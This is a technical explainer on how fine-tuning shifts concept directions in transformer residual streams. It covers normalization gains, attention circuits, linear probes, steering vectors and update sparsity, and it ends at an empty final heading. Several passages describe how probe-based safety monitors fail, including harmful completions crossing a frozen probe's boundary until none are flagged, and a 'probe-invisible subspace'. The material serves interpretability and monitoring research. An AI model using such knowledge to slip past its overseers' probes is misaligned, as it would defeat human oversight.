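# How changes to normalization gains and attention weights shift concept directions in the residual stream

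## The residual stream, what reads and writes it, and what counts as drift

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in turn. Properties of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, often correspond to directions in this vector space. Researchers use these directions to monitor models and sometimes to change their behavior.

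Fine-tuning is further training that turns a general model into, for example, a chat assistant or a reasoning model. It changes the model's weights, so a direction that fitted the old model may not fit the new one. Some forms of fine-tuning leave most weights unchanged, but whether a direction still fits also depends on which weights changed, because a few kinds of weight act on everything that passes through a layer.

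### How a layer reads and writes

Each layer has two sublayers: an attention unit, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Let x_l be the residual stream of one token just before sublayer l, written as a column vector of length d. Then

x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(Norm(x_l)),

where Norm is a normalization and f_l is the sublayer's own computation. (In an attention sublayer, f_l also takes in the normalized vectors of earlier tokens.) The stream at any depth is therefore the original token embedding plus everything that the sublayers have written so far.

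A sublayer reads the residual stream by normalizing the stream vector and then multiplying it by weight matrices, which are W_Q, W_K and W_V in attention and the input matrix in an MLP. It writes to the stream through the output projection W_O in attention or the output matrix in an MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one sublayer writes stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it by writing its negative. They measure how much a later sublayer reads from an earlier one by multiplying the later sublayer's reading matrix by the earlier one's writing matrix.

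The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream's additive structure does not make the whole model close to linear. Adding a vector v to the stream at one layer changes the input to every later sublayer. Each sublayer responds non-linearly, through its normalization, its MLP or its attention pattern, so the stream ten layers later does not simply equal its old value plus v. The additive structure alone does not determine whether a small change grows or fades with depth.

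### Normalization and its gain

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two common normalizations. In today's transformers it takes the form

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β.

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates of x, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Training sets the gain γ and the bias β, each a vector of length d. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean. Without a bias term, their version is

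RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = ‖x‖ / √d.

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" hypothesizes that LayerNorm is useful because its output doesn't depend on the scale of its input, a property RMSNorm keeps. Doubling x also doubles RMS(x), so the output stays the same. Before the gain is applied, every normalized vector lies on a sphere of radius √d. The gain then stretches or shrinks that sphere along each coordinate, by the same factors for every token.

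Early transformers normalized the output of each block, whereas modern ones consistently normalize before it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Some models do both. The gain of an input norm can be merged into the matrix that follows it, because W_Q(γ ⊙ u) = (W_Q Diag(γ))u, where Diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix with entries γ. The gain of an output norm rescales what the sublayer writes to the stream, with no matrix in between.

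### The two halves of attention

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their results. Within one head, W_Q, W_K and W_V each map the stream's d coordinates down to a much smaller number d_h, often 64 or 128, and W_O maps back up to d. Let n_i be the normalized stream of token i. Leaving aside the encoding of position, the head gives each pair of tokens a score,

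s_ij = (W_Q n_i)ᵀ(W_K n_j) / √d_h.

A softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights a_ij that sum to one over the tokens j up to and including i. The head then writes

Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V n_j

into the stream of token i. W_Q and W_K enter only through the product W_QᵀW_K, which sets the weights. W_V and W_O enter only through W_O W_V, which sets what each source token contributes. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the common names for these halves, the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

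The query-key and value-output halves of an attention head do different jobs, as in the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. Their tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it. In some heads that handle this split, the query-key half gives a high weight at the token "R" to an earlier " Ralph", and the value-output half raises the probability that "alph" comes next.

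The same work separates the two halves of an attention head with a thought experiment, in which the model runs once to record its attention patterns and then again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, each head is a linear function of its normalized inputs. A change to W_Q or W_K can alter only the proportions in which a head mixes its sources, while a change to W_V or W_O alters what each source contributes.

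### Concept directions, probes and steering vectors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works with harmful and harmless requests. The requests come from XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words: "How can I kill a Python process?" belongs to the first class and "How can I kill a person?" to the second. For each prompt he records the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens. The concept direction is the difference of the two class means,

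r = m_1 − m_0,

with m_1 the mean over unsafe prompts and m_0 the mean over safe ones.

A probe is a linear classifier trained on the same activations to show what an outside observer can recover from them. It computes a score w·x + b and flags the prompt when the score exceeds zero. Its weight vector w need not be parallel to r, since training gives little weight to a coordinate that varies widely for unrelated reasons, even if the class means differ there. Steering adds a vector αv to the stream, often with v = r, and measures how the output changes, to test whether the later layers respond to that direction.

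### Four changes that go by the name of drift

Drift is the difference δ = x'_l − x_l between two models' activations for the same input, token and layer, where the prime marks the fine-tuned successor. The layer must be the same because concept directions also rotate between layers of a single model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.285 (about 73°) between a concept's direction where it starts to form and its direction where it has settled, across 493 concept-model pairs. Comparing layer 15 of one model with layer 20 of its successor would mix this rotation with the effect of training.

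Averaging the drift over each class gives a useful identity:

r' = r + (δ̄_1 − δ̄_0).

The concept direction r moves only if the average drift differs between the two classes, so a drift that both classes share leaves r unchanged, however large it is. If r is short compared with the activations, even a modest drift in one class alone can rotate it substantially.

The simplest case of shared drift is a constant offset, x' = x + c, and fine-tuning on a narrow subject seems to produce something close to it. The fullest study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), reports δ averaged over 10,000 ordinary texts, at the first five tokens and the middle layer. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, yet adding a multiple of this average to the successor's activations made the successor produce text resembling that data. Mixing ordinary pretraining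 text into the fine-tuning set removed most of the effect, so broader training may not leave such a trace.

A constant offset c changes a fixed probe's score by w·c for every input. The ranking of prompts therefore stays the same, as does the AUC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one). Decisions at a fixed threshold can still go badly wrong. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmful completions moved across a frozen probe's boundary until the probe flagged none of them, although harmful and harmless completions remained separable.

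A change of length, x' = λx with λ positive, also preserves the ranking when λ is the same for all inputs. The probe now flags a prompt when w·x exceeds −b/λ instead of −b. The next sublayer's normalization removes λ, so that sublayer writes the same vector as before. But it adds that vector to a longer or shorter stream, so the vector makes up a smaller or larger share of the sum. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming prompts in four base models and 38% to 68% in the models distilled from them, while the AUC on the same test set moved by at most 0.042. Either an offset or a change of length would fit this result, and he did not separate the two.

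A rotation is a change in the direction of r, measured by the angle θ between r and r'. This angle depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, which can dominate a raw cosine, so Tsatsos first divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate. Rotation can lower the AUC of a fixed probe, but the probe registers only movement along w. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, activations can move in 4,095 other independent directions without changing the score. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that no probe in a given set detects. If the classes were two equal round clouds and the probe pointed along r, the probe would retain a fraction cos θ of the successor's class separation after a rotation by θ, or 87% at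 30°. Tsatsos's probes lost little or no AUC under rotations of 17° to 35°.

The remaining kind leaves the activations at layer l alone and changes how later layers read them. A new gain in a later layer can do this, as can a new W_Q, W_K, W_V or MLP input matrix. A probe at layer l won't detect the change, because the activations there are the same. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports a change in how vectors carry from one layer to later ones, in a model fine-tuned to detect vectors injected into its activations. In both the original and the fine-tuned model, an affine map predicted fairly well how an injected vector would change a later layer, but the two maps predicted changes in different directions. Only the change predicted by the fine-tuned model's map triggered detection. A change in how one layer is read will therefore usually appear in later layers as an offset, a change of length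 or a rotation, which a probe there might detect.

Conversely, a probe can fail even though the model behaves exactly as before. Multiplying the final activations by any invertible matrix A and the output matrix by A⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but may move every concept direction, so a moved direction does not prove that the model's behaviour changed. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, the final activations of two models with equal width and identical output scores can differ only by such a linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases.

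### From unchanged weights to unchanged directions

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs. In every model they examined, more than two thirds of the parameters were the same before and after. They call this share update sparsity.

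"The same" refers to stored values, usually in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with coarse steps. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a single update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's magnitude is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is roughly 0.00008. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate so that more updates would exceed this limit, and most of the apparent sparsity vanished. High sparsity is therefore weak evidence that training produced no updates for a given weight. The released model computes with the stored values, though, so a weight that rounds back to its old value causes no drift.

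Some evidence suggests that changing few weights causes little drift, and that concept directions stay in place when drift is small. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement-learning checkpoints had activations almost identical to those of their base models, with cosines of 0.9998 or higher. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that keeps the dominant directions of the weight matrices steady, and reports that the average hidden states also stayed close to the original model's. However, it compares those averages in a two-dimensional projection, which can reveal an offset but gives little information about the angle of a concept direction.

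The inference is weak because it counts weights as if they all had the same effect. Llama-3.1-8B has a stream of width 4,096 and 65 normalizations, so about 266,000 of its 8 billion parameters are gains. Fine-tuning could change every gain and nothing else, which would change the input to every sublayer while keeping update sparsity above 99.99%. Small changes to query and key weights can also have large effects because the softmax exponentiates the scores they produce. When two source tokens are nearly tied, a small change in score can decide which one a head mostly copies from. Changing an output projection alters the stream that all later sublayers read.

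Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates to most weight matrices, though sparse, were nearly full-rank. The changes are therefore not confined to a few directions, and almost any input to such a matrix will give a somewhat different output. How different depends on the size of the changes, which update sparsity doesn't measure.

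## How a normalization gain re-weights features

Most gains in a language model come directly before a weight matrix and can be merged into it, which researchers call folding. The folded matrix W Diag(γ) is W with each column j multiplied by γ_j, and column j holds every weight that W applies to coordinate j. Changing γ_j therefore has the same effect as rescaling column j.

One norm usually feeds several matrices, so changing one gain rescales a column in each of them by the same factor. In Llama-3.1-8B, the norm before attention feeds W_Q, W_K and W_V, which have 4,096, 1,024 and 1,024 rows, so each of its gains acts on 6,144 weights. The norm before the MLP feeds two matrices of 14,336 rows each, so each of its gains acts on 28,672 weights. Because the queries, keys and values share a gain for each coordinate, fine-tuning that gain can't make the queries more sensitive to the coordinate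 without doing the same to the keys and values.

The number of changed parameters also depends on whether the gains are folded. If fine-tuning alters all 4,096 gains of one MLP norm and nothing else, the stored model differs from the original in 4,096 numbers, but after folding it differs in about 117 million. Conversely, doubling one of these gains and halving the matching column in both matrices changes 28,673 stored numbers but doesn't change any output.

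LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a bias, but the same rewriting works. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the centring matrix C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones, so that Cx is x with its mean removed. With W acting on column vectors, this gives

W LayerNorm(x) = (1/σ(x)) W Diag(γ) C x + Wβ.

The product W Diag(γ) C replaces W, and Wβ is added to the sublayer's bias. Only the factor 1/σ(x) stays outside, because it depends on the input. It is one number per token and multiplies every coordinate equally, so it changes the overall scale of the token's input to the sublayer but not the relative weights of the coordinates.

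### Where the drift starts

The gain of an input norm acts on a copy of the stream. The sublayer reads γ ⊙ u, where u is the normalized vector, while x_l itself carries on unchanged along the residual path. If fine-tuning changed only the gain in front of sublayer l, then x'_l = x_l for every token of a given text, and a probe there detects nothing. Drift starts with the sublayer's next write. In an MLP,

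δ_{l+1} = f_l(γ' ⊙ u) − f_l(γ ⊙ u),

and in attention the same difference also includes the re-scaled vectors of earlier tokens. Even a large change to a gain causes little drift if the sublayer hardly uses that coordinate.

The effect of a new gain on recorded activations depends on where a researcher records them. Some tools record the normalized vector after the gain instead of the residual stream before normalization, and a new gain changes that vector directly. If u is the normalized vector before the gain γ, a probe with weights w computes w·(γ ⊙ u), which equals (γ ⊙ w)·u. Changing the gain therefore has the same effect on the scores as re-weighting the probe.

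*Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies norms by whether a linear map directly follows them. Llama has only input norms. Gemma 3 also has norms on the queries and keys, and output norms, which normalize a sublayer's output before it is added to the residual stream.

| Position of the norm | What one gain multiplies | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|
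| Before attention or an MLP | One coordinate that the sublayer reads | None until the sublayer writes; then possibly every coordinate |
| On a sublayer's output | One coordinate of the write | That coordinate changes directly, in proportion |
| On queries or keys | One coordinate inside a head | New attention weights change the head's write |
| Before the output matrix | One coordinate that the output matrix reads | None; only the logits change |

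With an output norm, the update becomes

x_{l+1} = x_l + γ_out ⊙ Norm(f_l(Norm(x_l))).

Raising one entry of γ_out by 10% raises the sublayer's contribution to that coordinate by 10% for every token. If the sublayer helps to separate harmful from harmless prompts along that coordinate, the concept direction just after the write also changes. The gains also set the overall size of the write, so doubling all of them doubles it. Doubling W_O has no effect, because the output norm divides out the factor of two. The gain cannot be absorbed into W_O while the norm stays in place, because re-scaling the rows of W_O would change the length by which the norm divides.

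A norm on queries and keys acts in the head's space, which has fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Its gain re-weights the terms of the dot product between a query and a key, so it can change only the attention weights. Wang and colleagues count these norms as output norms because their outputs go into a dot product rather than a fixed matrix.

The final norm is an input norm, but no sublayer after it writes to the stream, so changing its gain causes no drift at any layer if the text is fixed. When the model generates its own text, the new logits can lead to a different next token, which changes the input and therefore the stream from that point on. The logit lens, which passes intermediate activations through the final norm and the output matrix, would also give different readings of an unchanged stream.

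### How far a gain can turn a direction

Let r be a concept direction in the stream. Apart from the division by the token's length, the next sublayer reads it as γ ⊙ r. Suppose that one gain changes by a factor k, and that its coordinate holds a share p of the squared length of γ ⊙ r. The direction that the sublayer reads then turns by an angle θ with

tan θ = |k − 1| √(p(1 − p)) / (1 + (k − 1)p).

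If a direction is spread evenly over a stream's 4,096 coordinates, p is 1/4,096, and doubling the gain on one coordinate turns the direction by an angle θ of about 0.9°. If that coordinate holds 30% of the direction's squared length, the same doubling turns it by about 19°. In both cases, the doubling turns the vector entering the next matrix but leaves the stream at that point unchanged.

Doubling one gain turns a direction by at most 19.5°. This maximum occurs when the coordinate holds a third of the direction's squared length, so a share of thirty percent is close to the worst case. At larger shares, the direction already points mostly along that coordinate, so stretching it further changes the angle less.

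There is a similar limit when all the gains change at once. Let every gain change by a positive factor, and let κ be the largest factor divided by the smallest. The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about positive matrices, implies that

tan θ ≤ (κ − 1) / (2√κ).

If every gain stays within 1% of its old value, no direction can turn by more than 0.57° in the next sublayer's input. If every gain stays within 10%, the limit is 5.7°. If all the gains change by the same factor, no direction turns, but the sublayer's input grows or shrinks. In attention, this also makes the weights sharper or flatter. For an evenly spread direction, moving every gain up or down at random by 1.6% turns it about as far as doubling a single gain.

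These limits apply to the vector that enters the matrix. The matrix may amplify the part that changed and shrink the rest, so the angle can be larger in the output, and the non-linear steps that follow can increase it further. How far gains move in fine-tuning has to be measured.

### Why large coordinates matter

Coordinates in a trained model differ enough in size that a single one could hold a share as large as 30%. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found fixed coordinates with unusually large values on nearly all tokens in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens and exceeds 1,000 on the first token.

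They suggest that such a coordinate mainly adjusts the scale of the others. If a token's stream has 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100, the large coordinate raises the root mean square from 1 to about 1.86, so after normalization the ordinary coordinates have size 0.54 instead of 1. The large coordinate also makes up 71% of the squared length, so without a gain to shrink it, it would dominate the next sublayer's input.

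The learned gain prevents this. In one of Qiu and colleagues' baseline models, most gains stayed near 1, but the gain at the outlier coordinate, 304, fell as low as 0.004. In the example above, that gain would cut the outlier's share of what the sublayer reads from 71% to 0.004%. When the researchers added a small learned gate after each norm, giving the model another way to adjust its scale, the outliers shrank and the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73. This supports their view that the tiny gains exist to suppress the outliers.

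An outlier therefore makes a model sensitive to small absolute changes in one gain. The shift in what a matrix reads is

(γ'_j − γ_j) u_j w_j,

where w_j is column j of W. It grows with the size of the stream at that coordinate, whatever the size of the gain. Raising the gain in the example from 0.004 to 0.024 turns the token's vector, as the next sublayer reads it, by 1.8°. Raising an ordinary gain from 1 to 1.02 is an equal step, but it turns the vector by only 0.018°.

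That shift always points along w_j. If u_j is nearly the same for every token, as it may be for a persistent outlier, the new gain adds nearly the same vector to every read, much as a new bias would. The concept's direction at the input to the matrix then barely changes. But the shift can still move MLP units across their activation thresholds, which may change the write by different amounts for harmful and harmless prompts.

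A concept direction can have a large component on an outlier coordinate even if that coordinate varies little relative to its size. Suppose that the means of two classes differ by 0.05 on each ordinary coordinate and by 2 on the outlier, which is 2% of the outlier's size. The outlier then accounts for 28% of the concept direction's squared length in the residual stream. After a gain of 0.004 is applied, it accounts for almost none, and doubling that gain to 0.008 would make almost no difference. Resetting the gain to 1 would rotate the concept direction in the sublayer's input by about 32°. The share p in the formula must therefore be computed after applying the old gain.

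The effect of changing a gain also depends on its position. An input-norm gain comes after the division by RMS(x), so changing it affects only its own coordinate. An output-norm gain can change the outlier in the stream itself, which changes the RMS that every later norm divides by. Raising the outlier in the example from 100 to 110 would shrink all the other coordinates of the next sublayer's normalized input by about 7%, even if that sublayer's own gain stayed the same.

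In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) replaced gains far from the average in LLaMA-3.2-3B with the mean gain. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The original model scored 7.83. Replacing gains more than four standard deviations from the mean raised perplexity to 11.42, and lowering the threshold to two standard deviations raised it to 61.95. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen gains raised it only to 7.91 and 8.04.

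For comparison, at the threshold of two standard deviations, Raman and colleagues got a perplexity of 10.97 after replacing the outlying channels of the query, key and value matrices, and 15.38 after replacing those of the MLP matrices. So LLaMA-3.2-3B depends heavily on a few unusual gains. But moving a gain all the way to the mean is a far cruder change than a step of fine-tuning, and perplexity doesn't measure whether any particular concept direction turned.

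### Why models have gains at all

If folding can remove an input norm's gain, the gain adds nothing to what a finished model can compute. Wang and colleagues studied what it contributes to pre-training. Their 1.03-billion-parameter model has only 80,640 gains, less than 0.01% of its parameters. They trained Llama-style models of 0.12 billion parameters with and without gains. At the same peak learning rate, removing the gains raised the final loss by about 0.028, and the model without gains needed about 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. Tuning the learning rate separately for the model without gains reduced the gap in final loss to about 0.015.

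Their explanation is that gains change the path of training. In a simplified problem, a model has to learn a target matrix from random normalized inputs. Without gains, each column w_j moves straight towards its target w*_j at a rate equal to the remaining error. With gains, the column that matters is the folded one, a_j = γ_j w_j. The gradient for w_j carries one factor of γ_j, and any movement of w_j passes through γ_j again on its way to a_j. The gain moves as well, and that adds a further term. Together,

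da_j/dt = (γ_j² I + w_j w_jᵀ)(w*_j − a_j).

The bracket in front of the error is a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the training steps. Starting from γ_j = 1 and w_j = 0, training keeps γ_j² − ‖w_j‖² equal to 1, so the gain never falls below 1 and grows along with its column. The column learns faster as it grows. Wang and colleagues prove that in this setting the loss is lower with gains than without them at every moment after the start.

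The simplified problem leaves out a lot. Its gains can't fall below 1, but Qiu's baseline model had a gain of 0.004. Large models also usually train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. That would largely cancel the factor of γ_j in the gradient, leaving only the γ_j that scales w_j's effect on a_j. All the experiments concern pre-training, so the loss gap of 0.028 measures how much worse a new model does when trained without gains, not the effect of changing a finished model's gains by 1%.

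When fine-tuning changes column j of W, the change is multiplied by γ_j before it reaches the output. Where the gain is 0.004, fine-tuning can change the raw column a good deal with little effect, but a small change to the gain can matter because the residual stream is so large at that coordinate. The coordinates with the largest raw weight changes may therefore not be the ones where fine-tuning most changes the layer's function.

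When applied to gains, weight decay pulls them towards zero at each training step, regardless of the concepts in the data. Training code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs on whether to apply it to gains. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-style models with 0.5 billion parameters and got better results with decay on the input-norm gains and none on the output-norm gains. Decay shrinks every gain in a norm by the same proportion, so on its own it doesn't change any concept's direction at an input norm. At an output norm, it makes the sublayer's output smaller relative to the rest of the residual stream.

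Some small models train successfully only if weight decay also applies to the normalization parameters. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on logic problems where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The models using RMSNorm scored between 87.6% and 99.9% with weight decay on all parameters, but stayed between 49% and 55% when the normalization parameters were exempt. This fits a further proof by Wang's group that, in a simple model with noisy training, the gains can grow without limit unless decay limits them.

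### Training nothing but the norms

Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022) tested how much a model can learn through its norms alone. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, they froze the weight matrices and trained only the gains and biases of LayerNorm, a method they call LN-tuning. In BERT-large, an older text-classification model, LN-tuning trained 0.03% of the parameters. The average score over eight language-understanding datasets was 76.1, against 79.9 for training the whole model. Training all the model's bias vectors, about twice as many parameters as LN-tuning, gave 74.8.

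In a separate set of runs, training the gains and biases together gave an average score of 77.0, training only the biases gave 74.0, and training only the gains gave 71.3. The gains-only score is the most relevant to current models, since the usual form of RMSNorm has no bias. It is hard to tell how much of that score comes from the gains, because BERT needs a newly trained output layer for each task and the comparison includes no run that trains only that layer.

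BERT's gains also have a more direct effect than those of a Llama model. BERT normalizes after adding each sublayer's output, so that

x_{l+1} = LayerNorm(x_l + f_l(x_l)).

A gain in this position re-scales one coordinate of the whole stream, including what every earlier layer has written there, so concept directions can turn right after the norm. The re-scaled stream then continues along the residual path. GPT-2 is closer to today's designs because it normalizes before each sublayer. When summarizing dialogues, GPT-2-medium scored 42.77 with LN-tuning and 44.70 after training the whole model on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries.

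Qi and colleagues measured how far the parameters moved in BERT-large. In the later layers the gains moved further than the biases, although training the biases alone had given better scores, so the size of a movement is evidently a poor guide to its effect. They used learning rates of up to 0.01 for LN-tuning, higher than for any other method they tested. LN-tuning shows what gains and biases can do when training can change nothing else, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change the matrices instead.

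### Comparing weights before and after folding

The same function can be split between gain and matrix in many ways, so a comparison of raw matrices may partly reflect the split. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured this in GPT-2-small in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They looked for pairs of attention heads in which the later head reads what the earlier one writes, and compared two ways of scoring these links.

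The Composition Score is Elhage and colleagues' matrix product, divided by the sizes of its two factors:

‖W_later W_earlier‖ / (‖W_later‖ ‖W_earlier‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Directions in which the matrices have large weights dominate this score. The Projection Kernel ignores the size of the weights. Each head's matrix spans a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and the kernel measures the overlap between two such subspaces, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 64 if they coincide.

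Yamagiwa and colleagues took the 20 strongest links into each of three inputs of later heads: queries, keys and values. Then they folded the normalization gains into the weights and removed the mean from the matrices that write to the stream. Neither step changes the model's predictions. When they ranked the links again, 57 of the 60 stayed in the top 20 for their input under the Projection Kernel. Only 16 did under the Composition Score, including 1 of the 20 query links and 4 of the 20 key links.

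A raw matrix can have large weights on a coordinate with a small gain. The Composition Score then overstates a link that the model barely uses, and folding the gain into the matrix corrects this. This probably explains part of the difference, but the experiment applied folding and centring together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

A comparison of a base model's matrices with those of its fine-tuned successor should fold in both models' gains first. If only a gain has changed, the raw matrices are identical, and comparing them will show no difference. The Projection Kernel is stable, but it can miss drift. If a new gain made a head read its whole input twice as strongly, neither the subspace nor the kernel would change. A more direct measure is to apply the difference between the folded matrices, W' Diag(γ') − W Diag(γ), to normalized vectors from real text. This gives the change in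 what the sublayer reads, including the effect of any outliers.

TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying model internals, used to fold gains and centre the writing matrices by default when it loaded a model. Version 3, released in April 2026, deprecated the old loader in favour of one that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the conversion, and version 4 removed the old loader in September. The same analysis script can therefore use different matrices depending on the library version, and the user may not notice.

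Folding the gains leaves the stream unchanged, so it can't affect a probe, but centring the matrices that write to the stream removes the mean from every vector in it. The next LayerNorm would have removed the mean anyway, so the model's predictions stay the same, but a probe may have used it. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the same centring, also under the name "folding", to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm and speed up inference by 2% to 12%. If a researcher loads the original model with centred weights and its fine-tuned successor without them, the missing mean will look like drift from fine-tuning.

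## How far normalization gains move in post-training

Gains could cause drift that update sparsity doesn't reveal, but only if they move during post-training (the fine-tuning of a pre-trained model). Two groups have compared gains before and after post-training, and both found very little movement. One group counted the gains that changed, and the other compared the directions of whole gain vectors, a method that can miss large changes to a few gains.

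### Counting changed parameters

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after training, counting two bfloat16 values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of parameters unchanged across ten pairs of models and seven algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

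How many parameters change seems to depend more on the training data than on the type of algorithm. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91% of its parameters unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7% unchanged in a model that had not first been trained on similar text.

The tolerance inflates some of these figures. Tightening it to 10⁻⁸ lowers the share of unchanged parameters in Eurus-7B-KTO from 96.0% to 71.8%, and the twelve models checked at that tolerance range from 50% to 88%. Zhu and colleagues object to any fixed tolerance because the spacing between bfloat16 values grows with their magnitude. For example, 0.000001 and 0.000002 are about 134 steps apart in bfloat16, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ treats them as equal. Using a test equivalent to comparing the stored bits,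 they found 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning in a newer set of models.

The tolerance hides almost no changes to gains. The nearest values to 1 that the number format can store are 0.0039 below it and 0.0078 above it. These gaps are hundreds of times the tolerance, so any stored change to a gain near 1 would exceed it. The tolerance can hide a change to the next storable value only in values below about 0.002.

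Mukherjee and colleagues broke down the count by parameter type for two models, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. Updates to the attention and MLP matrices were about equally sparse in every layer, but almost no values changed in the normalization layers. Any drift in these two models must therefore come almost entirely from parameters other than the gains, mainly the matrices. The team also measured the rank of the matrix updates in four models and found that they were nearly full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

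They then repeated the DPO and PRIME training, freezing every parameter that hadn't changed the first time, which included nearly all the gains and most entries of the matrices. The new models did slightly better than the originals. The DPO model averaged 41.9 on five test sets, compared with 40.3 originally, and the PRIME model scored 72.2 on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 69.8. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gains, but it shows that training can succeed with nearly all of them frozen.

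### Comparing whole gain vectors

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared the gains of base models with those of their post-trained versions. They mainly studied instruction tuning and distillation from long reasoning texts. Both methods are supervised, so the work extends the evidence beyond reinforcement learning. Each block in these models has one RMSNorm before attention and one before the MLP.

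He and Cao had already found a simple rule for how post-training changes weight matrices, and they asked whether gains follow it too. A gain vector has only a length and a direction,

γ = ‖γ‖ · (γ / ‖γ‖),

and their rule predicts that post-training can change the length but not the direction. The cosine between the old and new gains was indeed 1 for the vast majority of normalization layers. The lengths changed by roughly similar factors, with some fluctuation between layers. He and Cao had expected post-training to strengthen some coordinates and weaken others. They concluded that it only rescales each gain vector as a whole.

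Multiplying every gain by the same factor α does not rotate any concept direction in the sublayer's input, but it changes how sharp attention is. It multiplies the queries and keys by α and the attention scores by α², so a 1% increase in the gains raises the scores by about 2%, unless the query and key matrices shrink to compensate.

### What a cosine near 1 can miss

He and Cao treat the cosine of 1 as proof that post-training doesn't single out any coordinates. A cosine is too blunt for that, because thousands of unchanged gains outweigh a few changed ones. Take 4,096 gains equal to 1 and raise ten of them by 20%. The dot product of the old and new vectors is 4,086 + 10 × 1.2 = 4,098. Their squared lengths are 4,096 and 4,086 + 10 × 1.44 = 4,100.4, so

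cos = 4,098 / √(4,096 × 4,100.4) ≈ 0.99995.

To four decimal places, that rounds to 1.0000. The vector's length grows by only 0.05%, so the length wouldn't reveal the change either.

When all gains start at 1, one minus the cosine similarity between the gains before and after post-training is about half the variance of their changes. A cosine of 0.99995 can therefore come from a 1% spread across all 4,096 gains, a 20% rise in ten of them or a 64% rise in a single one. These changes have very different effects on the next sublayer's input. The 1% spread turns an evenly spread concept direction by about 0.6°. Raising ten gains by 20% can turn a direction by up to 5.2° if much of it lies on those coordinates, and raising one gain by 64% can turn it by up to 14°.

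The cosine between the old and new gain vectors is least sensitive to the smallest gains. In the earlier example of an outlier coordinate, resetting a gain of 0.004 to 1 rotated a concept direction in the sublayer's input by about 32°. If the other 4,095 gains stay at 1, the cosine is still 0.9999.

Ordinary learning rates would also produce a cosine near 1 in most cases. In one of their own supervised runs, He and Cao used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If 2,000 steps of that size steadily raised half of the gains and lowered the other half, each gain would move by 0.04, but the cosine would still be 0.9992. The ratio γ'_j / γ_j for each coordinate, or just its largest and smallest values, would be a much better test of whether post-training changes some coordinates much more than others.

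### Why reinforcement learning leaves gains unchanged

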